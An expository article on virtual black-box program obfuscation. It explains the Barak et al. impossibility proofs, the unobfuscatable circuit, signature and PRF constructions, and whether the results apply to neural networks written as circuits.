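# Virtual black-box obfuscation: why it is impossible in general, and whether that applies to neural networks

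## What would it mean for a program to reveal only its inputs and outputs?

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still runs but nobody can find out how it works. For example, a company that has trained a neural network at great expense may want customers to run it on their own machines without revealing the weights or any traces of the training data in them. The usual solution is to keep the network on a server, where customers can submit inputs and see outputs but nothing else. Cryptographers call this oracle access, or black-box access. An obfuscator is an algorithm that would give the same protection without the server, by turning the program into another one that computes the same function but whose code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. In *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, Barak (2016) compares the result to a physical black box that people can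 run but cannot open.

Practical attempts to obfuscate programs have a poor record; hackers broke the scrambling system on DVDs, for example. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined a strong and natural form of secrecy, virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation, and proved that no obfuscator achieves it for every program. They first published the result in 2001 and gave the full version in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010). How much the result matters for a particular kind of program, such as neural networks, depends on the details of the definition.

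### Circuits, efficient algorithms and hard functions

The theory mostly treats a program as a Boolean circuit, a fixed wiring of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into a fixed number of output bits. For example, four gates can compute the exclusive-or of two bits a and b as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). The size of a circuit C, written |C|, is the length of its description, which grows with the number of gates.

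An algorithm is efficient if it runs in probabilistic polynomial time (PPT), which means that it may toss coins and that its running time is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of its input. Testing whether a number is prime is efficient in this sense, but trying all 2^k keys of length k is not. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem size grows. For example, the chance of guessing a k-bit key on the first try is 2^−k, which is negligible, while a probability of 1/k^10 is not.

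A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to invert. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) explains the idea with a login procedure. The computer stores f(password) instead of the password, so a thief who copies the stored values still has to invert f. The hash function SHA-256 is a standard candidate for a one-way function. A pseudorandom function (PRF) has a secret key, and no efficient observer without the key can tell its outputs from random ones. The cipher AES, applied to single blocks under a secret key, is commonly treated as a PRF.

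The impossibility theorem for circuits assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet, though not in the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST. This does not undermine the assumption, because the theorem needs only some one-way function to exist, and breaking one candidate does not rule out the others. *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) also counts AES and SHA-256 among the safer candidates because they have so little mathematical structure to exploit.

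### The definition

Barak and colleagues call a probabilistic algorithm O a circuit obfuscator if it meets three conditions:

1. Functionality: for every circuit C, O(C) is a circuit that computes the same function as C.
2. Polynomial slowdown: there is a polynomial p such that |O(C)| ≤ p(|C|) for every circuit C.
3. The virtual black-box property: for every PPT algorithm A there are a PPT algorithm S and a negligible function α such that, for every circuit C,

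| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1] | ≤ α(|C|).

The second condition is needed because, without a limit on size, an obfuscator could replace the circuit with a table of all its outputs, which contains only the inputs and outputs. For a circuit with 100 input bits, the table has 2^100 rows.

In the inequality, A is the attacker. It receives the obfuscated circuit, which it can run, take apart or rewrite, and then outputs a single bit. The first probability is the chance that this bit is 1, taken over the random choices of both O and A.

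S is the simulator. The superscript in S^C means that S has oracle access to C, so it can send inputs to C and read the outputs but cannot see the gates. Its only other input is 1^|C|, a string of |C| ones. The string gives S the size of the circuit and also limits its running time, since an efficient algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of its input. The inequality requires that A, given the code, and S, given only the oracle, output 1 almost equally often. The gap α must be negligible in the size of the circuit.

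Equivalently, for any yes-or-no property of circuits, the attacker's chance of answering correctly from the obfuscated code is at most negligibly higher than the simulator's chance of doing so from queries.

The definition uses a simulator because no single list of what an obfuscated program must hide would be right for every program. Barak gives the example of a program that prints its author's credit card number on input 0. No obfuscator can hide that number, because printing it is part of what the program does. If the number is instead in a comment that has no effect on the output, an obfuscator must hide it. In the first case, the simulator S can get the number by querying the oracle at 0, so the leak does not count against the obfuscator. In the second case, no query helps S, so an attacker who extracts the number from the code has shown that the obfuscator fails.

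The order of the clauses matters as much as the inequality. The definition fixes an attacker first, then a simulator for that attacker, and then requires the inequality to hold for every circuit. If one simulator had to work for all attackers, no obfuscator could qualify, because one attacker always prints 1, another always prints 0, and no simulator can match both. If the simulator could instead be chosen after the circuit, every obfuscator would pass, including one that returns its input unchanged. The attacker's chance of printing 1 on a known circuit is a fixed number, so a simulator could print 1 with that probability without making any queries.

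In Barak and colleagues' definition, the simulator is chosen after the attacker but before the circuit. It can therefore be tailored to the attacker, and can even run the attacker's code as a subroutine, but the same simulator must work for every circuit. Refuting an obfuscator means finding one attacker for which every simulator fails on some circuit.

### Four strengths, two of them hopeless

The attacker in the definition prints one bit. That was a choice. Barak and colleagues list four versions of what the attacker might be after, from the most demanding for the obfuscator to the least:

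- Any output at all. The simulator must produce output that no efficient test can tell from the attacker's.
- An output that stands in some chosen relation to the original program. The simulator must succeed about as often as the attacker.
- The value of some function of the original program, so that there is exactly one right answer.
- The value of a predicate, which is a function with a one-bit answer.

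A simple attack rules out the versions with arbitrary outputs and with relations. Let C be a PRF with its secret key built in, and let the attacker output the obfuscated circuit it received. This circuit agrees with C on many randomly chosen inputs, a relation that is easy to check. The simulator would have to write a program with the same property after querying C on only polynomially many of the 2^k possible inputs. C's outputs on the remaining inputs look random to the simulator, and a program that predicted them would break the PRF. The simulator therefore fails to satisfy the relation, and the same check distinguishes its output from the attacker's.

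This attack shows very little about obfuscation, because the attacker only has the working program they were given. They have not learned the key or anything else about the inside of C. The attack fails if the attacker must compute a function of C, because a function has a single right answer, whereas many circuits agree with C and a randomised obfuscator returns a different one each time.

An impossibility proof should therefore target the predicate version. If an obfuscator cannot hide even one bit, it cannot meet any stricter demand, and nobody can blame the failure on an unreasonable definition. Barak, writing for a general audience, states VBB in its most demanding form, but a proof against that form alone would be easier and show less.

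The same reasoning explains the definition's other lenient requirements. O can take any amount of time to run, and it has to handle only deterministic programs. These programs can be limited to circuits, whose inputs have a fixed length, rather than Turing machines, which accept inputs of any length. An obfuscator for Turing machines would yield one for circuits, so proving that no obfuscator exists for circuits also rules out one for Turing machines. Someone building an obfuscator would want stricter requirements. Barak and colleagues concede that their definition is already too weak for many of the uses people had in mind, which makes it more striking that it is impossible to satisfy.

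### Functions that are trivial to obfuscate

Some programs meet even the strictest version of the definition. One example is a linear scoring model with integer weights, which computes w1x1 + … + wnxn + b. A user who submits the all-zero input gets b, and an input with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere gives wi + b. After n + 1 queries, the user can write out the whole model.

An obfuscator for such models can query the circuit it receives, work out the weights, and build a new program from them. The simulator can make the same queries, build the same program, and run the attacker on it, so the two probabilities in the inequality are equal. Barak and colleagues point out that this works for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn exactly from queries, because the learning algorithm's output is itself the obfuscated program.

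The resulting program counts as obfuscated even though anyone can read its weights. VBB requires only that the code reveal no more than queries would, and here queries reveal everything. Obfuscation is difficult only for functions that cannot be learned from queries, of which pseudorandom functions (PRFs) are the extreme case. Any program that defeats every obfuscator must compute a function of this kind.

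### What people hoped to build

The idea appeared before the definition, in Diffie and Hellman's 1976 proposal for public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a separate secret key can decrypt it. They had no practical example of such a system, and their best argument that one might exist was, in effect, obfuscation. Someone would write an encryption program with the secret inside, then run it through a "one-way compiler" that turns readable source code into incomprehensible machine code. Publishing the compiled program would let everyone encrypt but only its author decrypt. Diffie and Hellman also recognized the problem with learnable functions, noting that the encryption function must be too complicated to identify from input-output pairs.

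Virtual black-box obfuscation would lead almost as directly to homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. The key holder could write a small program that contains the secret key, decrypts two encrypted bits, applies a logical operation such as AND, and encrypts the answer. If they published an obfuscated version, anyone could chain such steps into an arbitrary computation on encrypted data without seeing the data. Cryptographers had wanted this since 1978, and Craig Gentry found a construction in 2009 by a different method, as Barak recounts.

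A third use would be to replace the random oracle, a perfectly random function that designers of cryptographic protocols often assume everyone can query. Real systems use an ordinary hash function instead, with no guarantee that the protocol stays secure, and Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi had already shown that for some protocols no substitute is safe. For many others, an obfuscated PRF seemed a principled replacement, because its outputs look random and its code would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

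VBB obfuscation could also protect software. Barak and colleagues imagine that Alice has discovered a fast way to factor integers and wants to sell Bob a program that breaks the RSA cryptosystem without revealing her factoring method. Barak also gives a more everyday example, in which a program holds his decryption key but decrypts only the emails about one urgent project, so that a colleague can deal with them while Barak is on holiday. With VBB obfuscation, the colleague could have the program's code and still learn nothing about the rest of Barak's mail.

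Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker requirement called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Under iO, if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscations apart with more than negligible advantage. iO doesn't directly guarantee anything about circuits that compute different functions, and Barak and colleagues' impossibility proof does not rule it out.

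### A neural network is a circuit

A neural network running on a computer can be written as a circuit of logic gates such as AND and OR, even though textbooks describe it with real numbers and smooth functions. The computer stores each weight, and each number that passes between layers, as a string of, say, 8 or 16 bits. Multiplying two such numbers, adding them, or applying an activation function to one takes a fixed number of bits and produces a fixed number of bits, and a circuit can compute any operation of that kind.

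The size of the circuit grows in proportion to the number of arithmetic steps in the network, so it stays polynomial. Multiplying two 8-bit integers by the schoolbook method takes several hundred gates. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs performs a million multiplications and about as many additions, so it fits in roughly a billion gates, with the weights built in as constants.

Floating-point sums can depend on the order of addition, so the circuit has to use one fixed order. A language model that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time can be made into a circuit by setting a maximum length and connecting the repeated steps in sequence. If the model samples its tokens at random, the random bits can enter as extra inputs, and the rest of the computation is deterministic.

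The definition of Barak and colleagues then applies to a network as it stands. A customer paying per query could answer any yes-or-no question about the model nearly as well as a customer holding a VBB-obfuscated copy. Obfuscation would not stop people from copying whatever they can already copy through queries. An obfuscator for all circuits would also have worked on every finite-precision network. But the impossibility of such an obfuscator does not by itself rule out one for neural networks, because an obfuscator could fail on a few peculiar circuits and still work on every network anyone has trained.

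## Why can no obfuscator work for every program?

The impossibility proof relies on running one program on the code of another. Barak and colleagues write a program that holds a secret and a tester that checks other programs for that secret. They then join the two into one program, and finally rework the tester so that the attack also works on circuits. The theorem numbers below follow their 2010 manuscript. In the 2012 journal version, the theorems after Lemma 3.6 are numbered one lower.

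### A program with a secret, and a tester

Pick two secret strings α and β at random, each k bits long. (In the definition of VBB, α stood for a negligible gap. From here on α is a string, and ε is the gap.) The program C returns β on input α and a string of k zeros, written 0^k, on every other input:

C(x) = β if x = α, and C(x) = 0^k otherwise.

The program D also contains α and β, but its input is the code of some program P. D runs P on α and checks the result:

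D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and D(P) = 0 otherwise.

An attacker who receives the obfuscated programs O(C) and O(D) can run O(D) on O(C) and print the answer without understanding any of the obfuscated code. This works because an obfuscator must preserve what a program computes. O(C) still returns β on input α, and O(D) still outputs 1 when given any program that does so, however that program is written.

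Barak and colleagues show that this answer carries information by comparing C with a program Z that returns 0^k on every input. C and Z differ on at most one of the 2^k inputs.

For example, let k = 4, α = 1011 and β = 0110. C returns 0110 on input 1011 and 0000 on the other fifteen inputs. When the attacker runs D on C's code, D runs that code on 1011, gets 0110 and outputs 1. If the attacker has Z's code instead, D gets 0000 and outputs 0. D would output 1 for Z only if β were 0000, which is one of its sixteen possible values, and in that case C and Z would be the same function.

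Someone with only oracle access has to guess. Three different queries to C include 1011 with probability 3/16, and otherwise they all return 0000, as Z would. The person could also write a program P and submit it to D, but the probability that P(α) equals a random β is only 1/16. They cannot submit C itself, because they don't have its code, or a program that forwards its input to the C oracle, because D accepts only self-contained code.

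### The contradiction

A is the attacker, and S is any efficient simulator with oracle access to both programs. For general k, three facts hold when α and β are random.

1. With the real pair, Pr[A(O(C), O(D)) = 1] = 1.
2. With the all-zero program in place of C, Pr[A(O(Z), O(D)) = 1] = 2^−k.
3. With queries only, | Pr[S^(C,D)(1^k) = 1] − Pr[S^(Z,D)(1^k) = 1] | ≤ 2^−Ω(k).

Ω(k) means at least some constant times k, so the bound in the last line shrinks exponentially as k grows. In 2001, Barak and colleagues gave the probability for Z as 0. They later changed it to 2^−k to allow for the case where β is all zeros.

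S can behave differently with C than with Z only if it gets a nonzero answer. Until then, its coin tosses alone determine its queries, and each query has at most a 2^−k chance of getting a nonzero answer. If S makes q queries, the chance that it ever gets one is therefore at most q/2^k.

Now suppose that some obfuscator had the VBB property for pairs of programs. Then some simulator would match A up to a negligible ε on every pair, and so on average over random α and β. The first fact implies that this simulator would output 1 on C and D with probability at least 1 − ε, and the second implies that it would output 1 on Z and D with probability at most 2^−k + ε. These probabilities differ by at least 1 − 2^−k − 2ε, which is close to 1 for large k, but the bound on S implies that they differ by almost nothing. So neither the simulator nor the obfuscator can exist.

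At k = 4 the contradiction is weak, because sixteen queries to C are enough to find α. At k = 128, someone with the code still needs to run D only once, but someone who can only make queries has almost no chance of finding α. Making 2^60 queries would take about 36 years at a billion queries per second, and would find α with probability of about 2^60/2^128 = 2^−68, or roughly 3 in 10^21.

If the programs are Turing machines, the code D runs might never halt. Barak and colleagues therefore make D stop after a set number of steps and output 0 if the code hasn't finished. The limit has to be high enough for O(C) to finish, and the polynomial slowdown condition makes this possible. If C takes 10k steps on a k-bit input, O(C) takes at most p(10k) steps for some fixed polynomial p, so D can use p(10k) as its limit.

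### Joining the two programs

The definition of VBB concerns a single program, so a defender of obfuscation could reply that nobody should publish two programs with a shared secret. Barak and colleagues answer this by joining the programs with a selector bit:

(C#D)(0, x) = C(x) and (C#D)(1, x) = D(x).

Oracle access to C#D is the same as oracle access to C and D separately. An attacker with the code of F, an obfuscated version of C#D, can also split F into two programs. Fixing the selector at 0 gives a program F0 that computes C, and fixing it at 1 gives a program F1 that computes D. The attacker then runs F1 on the code of F0.

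The comparison program is now Z#D, and all three probabilities stay the same. This proves that no obfuscator works for every Turing machine (Theorem 3.5). The proof doesn't need to assume that one-way functions exist, because its only secrets are two random strings.

The argument fails for circuits. A Turing machine can read an input of any length, but a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a circuit version of D can take as input only code up to some maximum length m. This limit isn't a problem when the obfuscator handles C and D separately, because O(C) has size at most p(|C|) and D can be designed with m at least that large.

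Once the programs are joined, F0 is the entire obfuscated circuit with one input wire fixed at 0. It still includes D's m input wires, and describing a circuit with m input wires takes more than m bits, so F0 is too long for F1 to read. For example, if D accepts a million bits, F0 is longer than a million bits even if the obfuscator adds nothing, and raising the limit to a billion makes F0 longer than a billion. The attacker could try to remove the parts of F0 that only D needs, but the obfuscator might have mixed them with the rest.

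### Feeding in a circuit one gate at a time

Barak and colleagues get around this by redesigning D so that it never reads a whole circuit. The attacker keeps the circuit and works through it using D, which processes one gate per query. D must not reveal α or any value inside the computation, or someone with only oracle access could learn them too, so D encrypts everything it returns during the computation.

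The encryption scheme has a secret key K and encrypts one bit at a time. To encrypt a bit b, it picks a fresh random string r of k bits and outputs the pair

Enc(b) = (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b),

where f_K is a pseudorandom function with a one-bit output and ⊕ is exclusive-or. Anyone with K can compute f_K(r) and recover b. To anyone else, f_K(r) looks like a coin toss, so the pair reveals nothing about b.

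The new D contains K, α and β, and offers three operations:

- E takes a position i and returns an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
- Hom takes two ciphertexts and the truth table of a two-input logical operation. It decrypts both bits, applies the operation, and returns a fresh encryption of the result.
- B takes k ciphertexts and decrypts them. If the resulting bits are β, it returns α, and otherwise it returns zeros.

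Hom, the small program that people had hoped to obfuscate to get homomorphic encryption, is used here as one part of a program designed to defeat obfuscation.

Given any circuit F0 that computes C, the attacker recovers α as follows:

1. Query E for encryptions of all k bits of α, and assign them to the input wires of F0.
2. Go through the gates of F0 in order. For each gate, send Hom the ciphertexts on its input wires along with its truth table, and assign the reply to its output wire.
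3. Send B the ciphertexts on the output wires of F0.

The output wires carry encryptions of F0(α), which is β, so B returns α. A NOT gate has only one input, but the attacker can use a two-input truth table that ignores the second input.

The size of F0 now affects only the number of queries, not their length. With k = 128, a ciphertext has 129 bits. A query to Hom consists of two ciphertexts and a four-bit truth table, for a total of 262 bits, and a query to B takes 128 × 129 = 16,512 bits. Both lengths stay the same however many gates the obfuscated circuit has.

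This encryption uses randomness, but the programs in the definition of VBB are deterministic. Barak and colleagues fix this by giving D another pseudorandom function with its own key, which D applies to each query to generate the random string r. Repeating a query then gives the same reply, but replies to different queries still look as if D had used fresh randomness.

### An example with one AND gate

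Take k = 4, α = 1011 and β = 0110 again. A circuit for C can test whether its input is 1011 with four gates:

- g1 = x1 AND x3
- g2 = NOT x2
- g3 = g2 AND x4
- g4 = g1 AND g3

Its output is (0, g4, g4, 0), which is 0110 if the input is 1011 and 0000 otherwise.

To process g1, the attacker needs encryptions of the first and third bits of α, both of which are 1. Suppose E picks r = 0110 for the first bit, and f_K(0110) = 1. The reply is (0110, 1 ⊕ 1) = (0110, 0). For the third bit, suppose E picks r = 1001, and f_K(1001) = 0. The reply is (1001, 0 ⊕ 1) = (1001, 1). The two ciphertexts end in different bits even though both encrypt 1.

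The attacker sends both to Hom with the truth table for AND, 0001. Hom decrypts them and gets 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. It computes 1 AND 1 = 1 and picks a new string, say r = 1100. If f_K(1100) = 1, it returns (1100, 1 ⊕ 1) = (1100, 0). The attacker now has an encryption of the value of g1 but doesn't know the value.

The attacker evaluates the remaining gates with three more queries to Hom. Another query, with the truth table 0000, produces an encryption of 0 for the two constant outputs. The attacker then sends B four ciphertexts that decrypt to 0110, and B returns 1011. The whole attack takes ten queries to D: four to E, five to Hom and one to B.

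Here the attacker used D only as an oracle to find α, but needed the code of C to know which gate came next.

### Why queries still reveal nothing

Hom decrypts any ciphertext it is given, but it always encrypts its result again before returning it. Claim 3.7 shows that this prevents an efficient algorithm that can query Hom and request encryptions of its choice from telling an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1 with more than negligible advantage. If Hom returned the decrypted bits instead, anyone with a ciphertext (r, c) could recover the hidden bit by submitting (r, c ⊕ 1) and flipping the answer.

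Barak and colleagues prove the claim with a hybrid argument. They change the real situation into a harmless one in many small steps and show that no single step makes a noticeable difference. Suppose an algorithm T makes q queries to Hom. In experiment i, Hom answers the first i queries correctly and the rest with encryptions of 0. Experiment q is the real situation. In experiment 0, Hom is useless because T could produce all of Hom's answers by requesting encryptions of 0.

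If T's probability of outputting 1 differs by δ between experiments 0 and q, it must differ by at least δ/q between some neighbouring experiments i and i + 1. These two experiments differ only in how Hom answers query i + 1, and only when the honest answer is an encryption of 1. T could therefore tell a single encryption of 1 from a single encryption of 0.

Someone could use T to break the original encryption scheme. They would answer T's first i queries correctly, by decrypting the ciphertexts and encrypting the results. They would then give T the ciphertext they want to break as the next answer, and answer every later query with an encryption of 0. This attack requires access to decryption only before the target ciphertext arrives. The scheme is secure against such attacks because the earlier decryptions reveal f_K only on strings that have already come up, and the target uses a fresh random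 r that almost certainly isn't among them.

So δ/q is negligible, and δ is too, because q is polynomial. For example, an advantage of 1% over a million queries would mean an advantage of at least 10^−8 in breaking a single ciphertext, which is far more than a good pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key should allow.

The proof must still show that someone with oracle access to the whole of D cannot find α. B returns something other than zeros only if it receives encryptions of β. No other part of D depends on β, so each attempt to supply these succeeds with probability about 2^−k, and removing B makes almost no difference. By Claim 3.7, E can then return encryptions of 0 instead of encryptions of α's bits, and a further hybrid argument replaces these one at a time. None of the answers then depends on α, so a simulator can only guess it, and the guess is correct with probability 2^−k.

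Lemma 3.6 collects these results. If one-way functions exist, D has polynomial size, and anyone who can query D and has a circuit that maps α to β can find α efficiently. Without such a circuit, no efficient algorithm that queries D finds α with more than negligible probability. The lemma assumes one-way functions because the encryption scheme needs a pseudorandom function, which can be built from a one-way function.

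### The theorem for circuits

By Theorem 3.8, no obfuscator works for all circuits if one-way functions exist. The proof compares C#D with Z#D, using the new D. The attacker splits the obfuscated circuit into F0 and F1, uses the gate-by-gate procedure to get a candidate for α, and runs F0 on it. The attacker outputs 1 if the result is nonzero.

If the circuit came from C#D, the candidate is α and F0 returns β, so the attacker outputs 1 unless β is all zeros, which happens with probability 2^−k. The attacker therefore outputs 1 with probability 1 − 2^−k. If the circuit came from Z#D, F0 returns zeros on every input, so the attacker never outputs 1.

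A simulator with only oracle access can notice a difference only by querying C on α. Until then, C returns only zeros, which don't help it find α, and by Lemma 3.6, D doesn't help either. The simulator's two probabilities therefore differ by a negligible amount, while the attacker's differ by almost 1, which contradicts the VBB property. Barak and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the simulator's gap is exponentially small. They changed this to negligible in the journal version because the pseudorandom function guarantees no more than that.

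Fully homomorphic encryption makes the construction shorter, because the attacker can compute on encrypted bits without Hom. The lecture notes *Program Obfuscation* describe a single circuit that contains α, β, a decryption key and a secret bit b. It returns an encryption of α on input 0, β on input α, and b on any ciphertext that decrypts to β. (The notes mistakenly swap α and β in the middle case.) An attacker with the code gets the encryption of α, evaluates the circuit on it homomorphically to get an encryption of β, and feeds this back into the circuit to get b. Barak and colleagues' version is longer but needs only one-way functions.

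### Dropping the assumption

Theorem 3.8 assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved, but efficient obfuscators are impossible even without that assumption. Lemma 3.9 shows that an efficient obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function, and Theorem 3.8 would then rule the obfuscator out.

The proof uses a circuit that returns a secret bit b on input α and 0 on every other input. Let r be the obfuscator's random choices, and let f(α, b, r) be the resulting obfuscated circuit. If the obfuscator is efficient, f is easy to compute.

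If b is 1, the obfuscated circuit returns 1 on exactly one input, and if b is 0, it never returns 1. The circuit therefore determines b, even though b may be hard to find, so anyone who inverted f would learn b. But someone with only oracle access can guess b with probability at most negligibly better than 1/2, because they almost certainly never query α. By the VBB property, someone with the code can't do noticeably better either. So nobody can efficiently invert f with more than negligible probability.

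Theorem 3.8 rules out all circuit obfuscators if one-way functions exist, and Lemma 3.9 rules out all efficient ones if they don't. Together they prove Corollary 3.10, that no efficient obfuscator works for every circuit, without any unproved assumption. The assumption that one-way functions exist is needed only to rule out obfuscators that take more than polynomial time to run.

### Recovering the whole source

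In the proof of Theorem 3.8, the attacker learns one bit: whether the circuit came from C#D or Z#D. The short conference paper that Barak and colleagues published in 2001 did not go beyond this result, but the full version includes a much stronger one, Theorem 3.11. If one-way functions exist, there is a family of circuits whose complete source code an attacker can recover from any equivalent circuit.

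Barak and colleagues build this family by adding a third component to C#D. They pick another random k-bit string γ and write a program C′ that, given α, returns γ and the source code of D, and given any other input, returns zeros. The full circuit is C#D#C′, with a longer selector to choose among the three.

An attacker who has any circuit that computes the same function can split it into its three components and find α with the gate-by-gate procedure. Running the first component on α gives β, and running the third gives γ and the source code of D. The attacker can then write out C, D and C′ exactly as they were before obfuscation. This works whatever the obfuscator did to the code, because the program returns the missing parts to anyone who has α.

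The attack is also fast. It makes about one query per gate, and each query runs the circuit once, so the time grows roughly with the square of the circuit's size. A circuit with a million gates needs about 10^12 gate evaluations, which take around a quarter of an hour at a billion per second.

No efficient algorithm with only oracle access can distinguish γ from a fresh random string with more than negligible advantage. The algorithm would need α to make C′ return anything but zeros, and by Lemma 3.6 it can't find α.

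The theorem therefore applies to obfuscators that have a much easier job than the definition of VBB gives them. Barak and colleagues list several ways to relax the requirements without making obfuscation possible:

- The obfuscator can take unlimited time, or be any random process at all.
- It has to work only on circuits from this one family, and only on a non-negligible fraction of them.
- It has to hide only one bit, such as the first bit of γ, from one attacker that its designer knows in advance.

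The theorem shows that a single attacker defeats every obfuscator, even one designed specifically to resist that attacker. This is a stronger result than refuting VBB requires, since it would be enough to find a different attacker for each obfuscator.

Recovering the source code also defeats some kinds of watermarking. A software company might want to hide a mark in each copy of a program, without changing what the program computes, so that it can trace leaked copies. Barak and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, no such marking scheme can protect every program whose code is hard to reconstruct from queries. An attacker with a marked copy of a circuit from the family above can rebuild the original, which almost certainly has no mark.

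### Code as an input to other programs

Barak and colleagues trace all of their impossibility proofs to one difference between code and oracle access. Code is a short, complete description of a function, and other programs can take that description as input. An oracle gives only the function's value at one point at a time. For C with k = 128, a full table of its values would have 2^128 rows, while a circuit that computes all of them can have a few hundred gates.

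An obfuscator can make the circuit larger and harder to read, but the result must still be a circuit of polynomial size that computes C, and D works with any such circuit. The attacker only has to pass each gate to D in the right order, without working out what the gate is for. Making code incomprehensible to people therefore gives no protection against this attack.

The difference disappears for functions that anyone can learn exactly from queries, such as the linear scoring model. C is about the simplest function that can't be learned this way. It returns zeros on every input except one, and nobody can find that input by querying C.

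## How contrived are the programs that defeat obfuscation?

The circuit C#D#C′ has no use except to defeat obfuscators. Barak and colleagues call it "somewhat contrived" and remark that impossibility results usually come from examples of this kind. But two further theorems in the same work show that useful programs, such as those that sign documents, can contain the counterexample, and that it also fits into a very limited class of circuits. These theorems weaken the objection a software company could raise, that it never planned to sell a program like C#D#C′.

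### A signing program that gives away its key

In a digital signature scheme, the signer uses a secret key SK to sign a message m, and anyone can check the signature with a public verification key. The scheme is secure if an attacker who obtains signatures on messages of their choice still cannot produce a valid signature on a new message.

By Theorem 4.11 (4.10 in the journal version), if secure signature schemes exist, then some secure scheme is unobfuscatable, which means that an efficient algorithm can extract the signing key from any circuit that signs with it. Barak and colleagues build one by modifying an arbitrary secure scheme. Along with SK, the key generator picks a random circuit U from the unobfuscatable family of Theorem 3.11, with a secret string γ as long as SK. The new signer returns three things:

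Sign′(m) = (Sign(m), U(m), SK ⊕ γ).

The verifier checks the ordinary signature and ignores the rest. Someone who has any circuit for Sign′, however scrambled, can recover the key as follows:

1. Run the circuit on any message and read off SK ⊕ γ.
2. Keep only the output wires that carry U(m). What remains is a circuit that computes U.
3. Reconstruct the original source code of U from that circuit, as Theorem 3.11 allows, and read off γ.
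4. Compute (SK ⊕ γ) ⊕ γ = SK.

For example, if SK = 1100 and γ = 0101, every signature ends in 1001, and 1001 ⊕ 0101 gives back 1100.

Someone who can only request signatures also sees 1001 each time but doesn't know γ, and this keeps the scheme secure. If a forger could break it, replacing γ in the masked key with a fresh random string z would change the forger's success rate only negligibly. Otherwise, someone who can only query U could tell γ from a random string by running the forger and checking whether its forgeries are valid, which Theorem 3.11 rules out.

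After the replacement, SK ⊕ z is a random string, and U does not depend on SK. An attacker on the original scheme could therefore generate both parts, attach them to ordinary signatures, and use the forger to break the scheme. The original scheme is secure, so no such forger exists.

### Encryption, pseudorandom functions and message authentication

The same construction works for private-key encryption, in which one secret key both encrypts and decrypts. The new ciphertext consists of an ordinary encryption of m, the output of a randomised version of U on m, and SK ⊕ γ. A ciphertext must hide its message, but the second part of this one depends on m. Barak and colleagues show that U's output hides its input except on a negligible fraction of inputs. Those inputs depend on strings in the secret key, so an attacker who chooses messages has almost no chance of picking one of them.

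Secure encryption also has to be random, so that two encryptions of the same message look unrelated. Barak and colleagues therefore count a circuit as a version of the encryptor if it produces the same distribution of ciphertexts for every message. Letting the user choose the random bits would have made the theorem trivial. An encryptor could append r ⊕ SK to each ciphertext, where r is a string of its random bits and SK is the secret key, and a user who set r to zeros would learn the key with a single query.

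A PRF needs a different construction, because a fixed string such as SK ⊕ γ at the end of every output would not look random. Barak and colleagues instead modify the unobfuscatable family. Its circuits return zeros on most inputs, and elsewhere they mostly return ciphertexts that already look random. Replacing the zeros with values of another PRF makes the whole family pseudorandom, and an attacker can still extract the key from any code. The result also covers message authentication, because a PRF can compute the tag that two people who share a key attach to each message to show that nobody has altered it.

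These constructions rule out a general method for turning private-key encryption into public-key encryption by obfuscating the encryption program, a hope that went back to Diffie and Hellman. For the schemes above, anyone with a working encryption program can recover the key. The attack requires only that the program be efficient and correct, so it works whatever definition of secrecy the obfuscator was meant to satisfy. Public-key encryption itself is unaffected, because its designers start from schemes whose encryption program is safe to publish and don't need a method that works for every private-key scheme.

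Obfuscated PRFs also fail as a general replacement for random oracles, for example in the Fiat–Shamir method, which turns a three-step identification protocol into a signature scheme. In the protocol, a prover sends a value *a*, a verifier replies with a random challenge *b*, and the prover answers with *c*. Anyone who can choose *a* and *b* together can fake a convincing conversation without the prover's secret. To sign a message, the signer therefore gets *b* by submitting *a*, the message and the public key to a random oracle.

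Barak and colleagues construct a PRF that makes this signature scheme insecure. For one secret message m0, the function computes a fake conversation from a built-in random string, and returns that conversation's challenge b when it receives the matching a. Someone who can only query the function will almost never find m0, so its outputs still look random. But an attacker with any circuit for the function can extract m0 and the built-in string, recompute the fake conversation, and use it as a valid signature on m0.

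These programs are still contrived, since no sensible engineer would write a signer that attaches its own masked key to every signature. But they meet the standard definitions of security. Belonging to a secure signature scheme is therefore not enough to show that a signing program is safe to obfuscate, because Sign′ belongs to one too. An argument for safety has to use some further property of the particular scheme.

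### Limiting the programs to shallow circuits

Another way to exclude contrived programs would be to obfuscate only simple ones. Complexity theorists often measure simplicity by a circuit's depth, the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the functions that threshold circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can compute, where constant depth means that the depth stays the same however long the input is.

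A threshold gate multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a fixed threshold. A simple artificial neuron follows the same rule. With n inputs and all weights equal to 1, a threshold of n gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR.

Two layers of such gates can compute whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. For three bits, gates T1, T2 and T3 check for at least one, two and three 1s, and a final gate outputs 1 if T1 − T2 + T3 is at least 1. The input 101 gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and 111 gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The same design handles n bits with n + 1 gates, whereas constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomially many.

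Theorem 4.12 shows that TC0 contains unobfuscatable families if factoring Blum integers is hard. A Blum integer is a product of two different primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 7 × 11 = 77. The same conclusion follows from the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. This is the assumption that, in a suitable group with generator g, someone who sees g^a and g^b for random a and b cannot efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random element.

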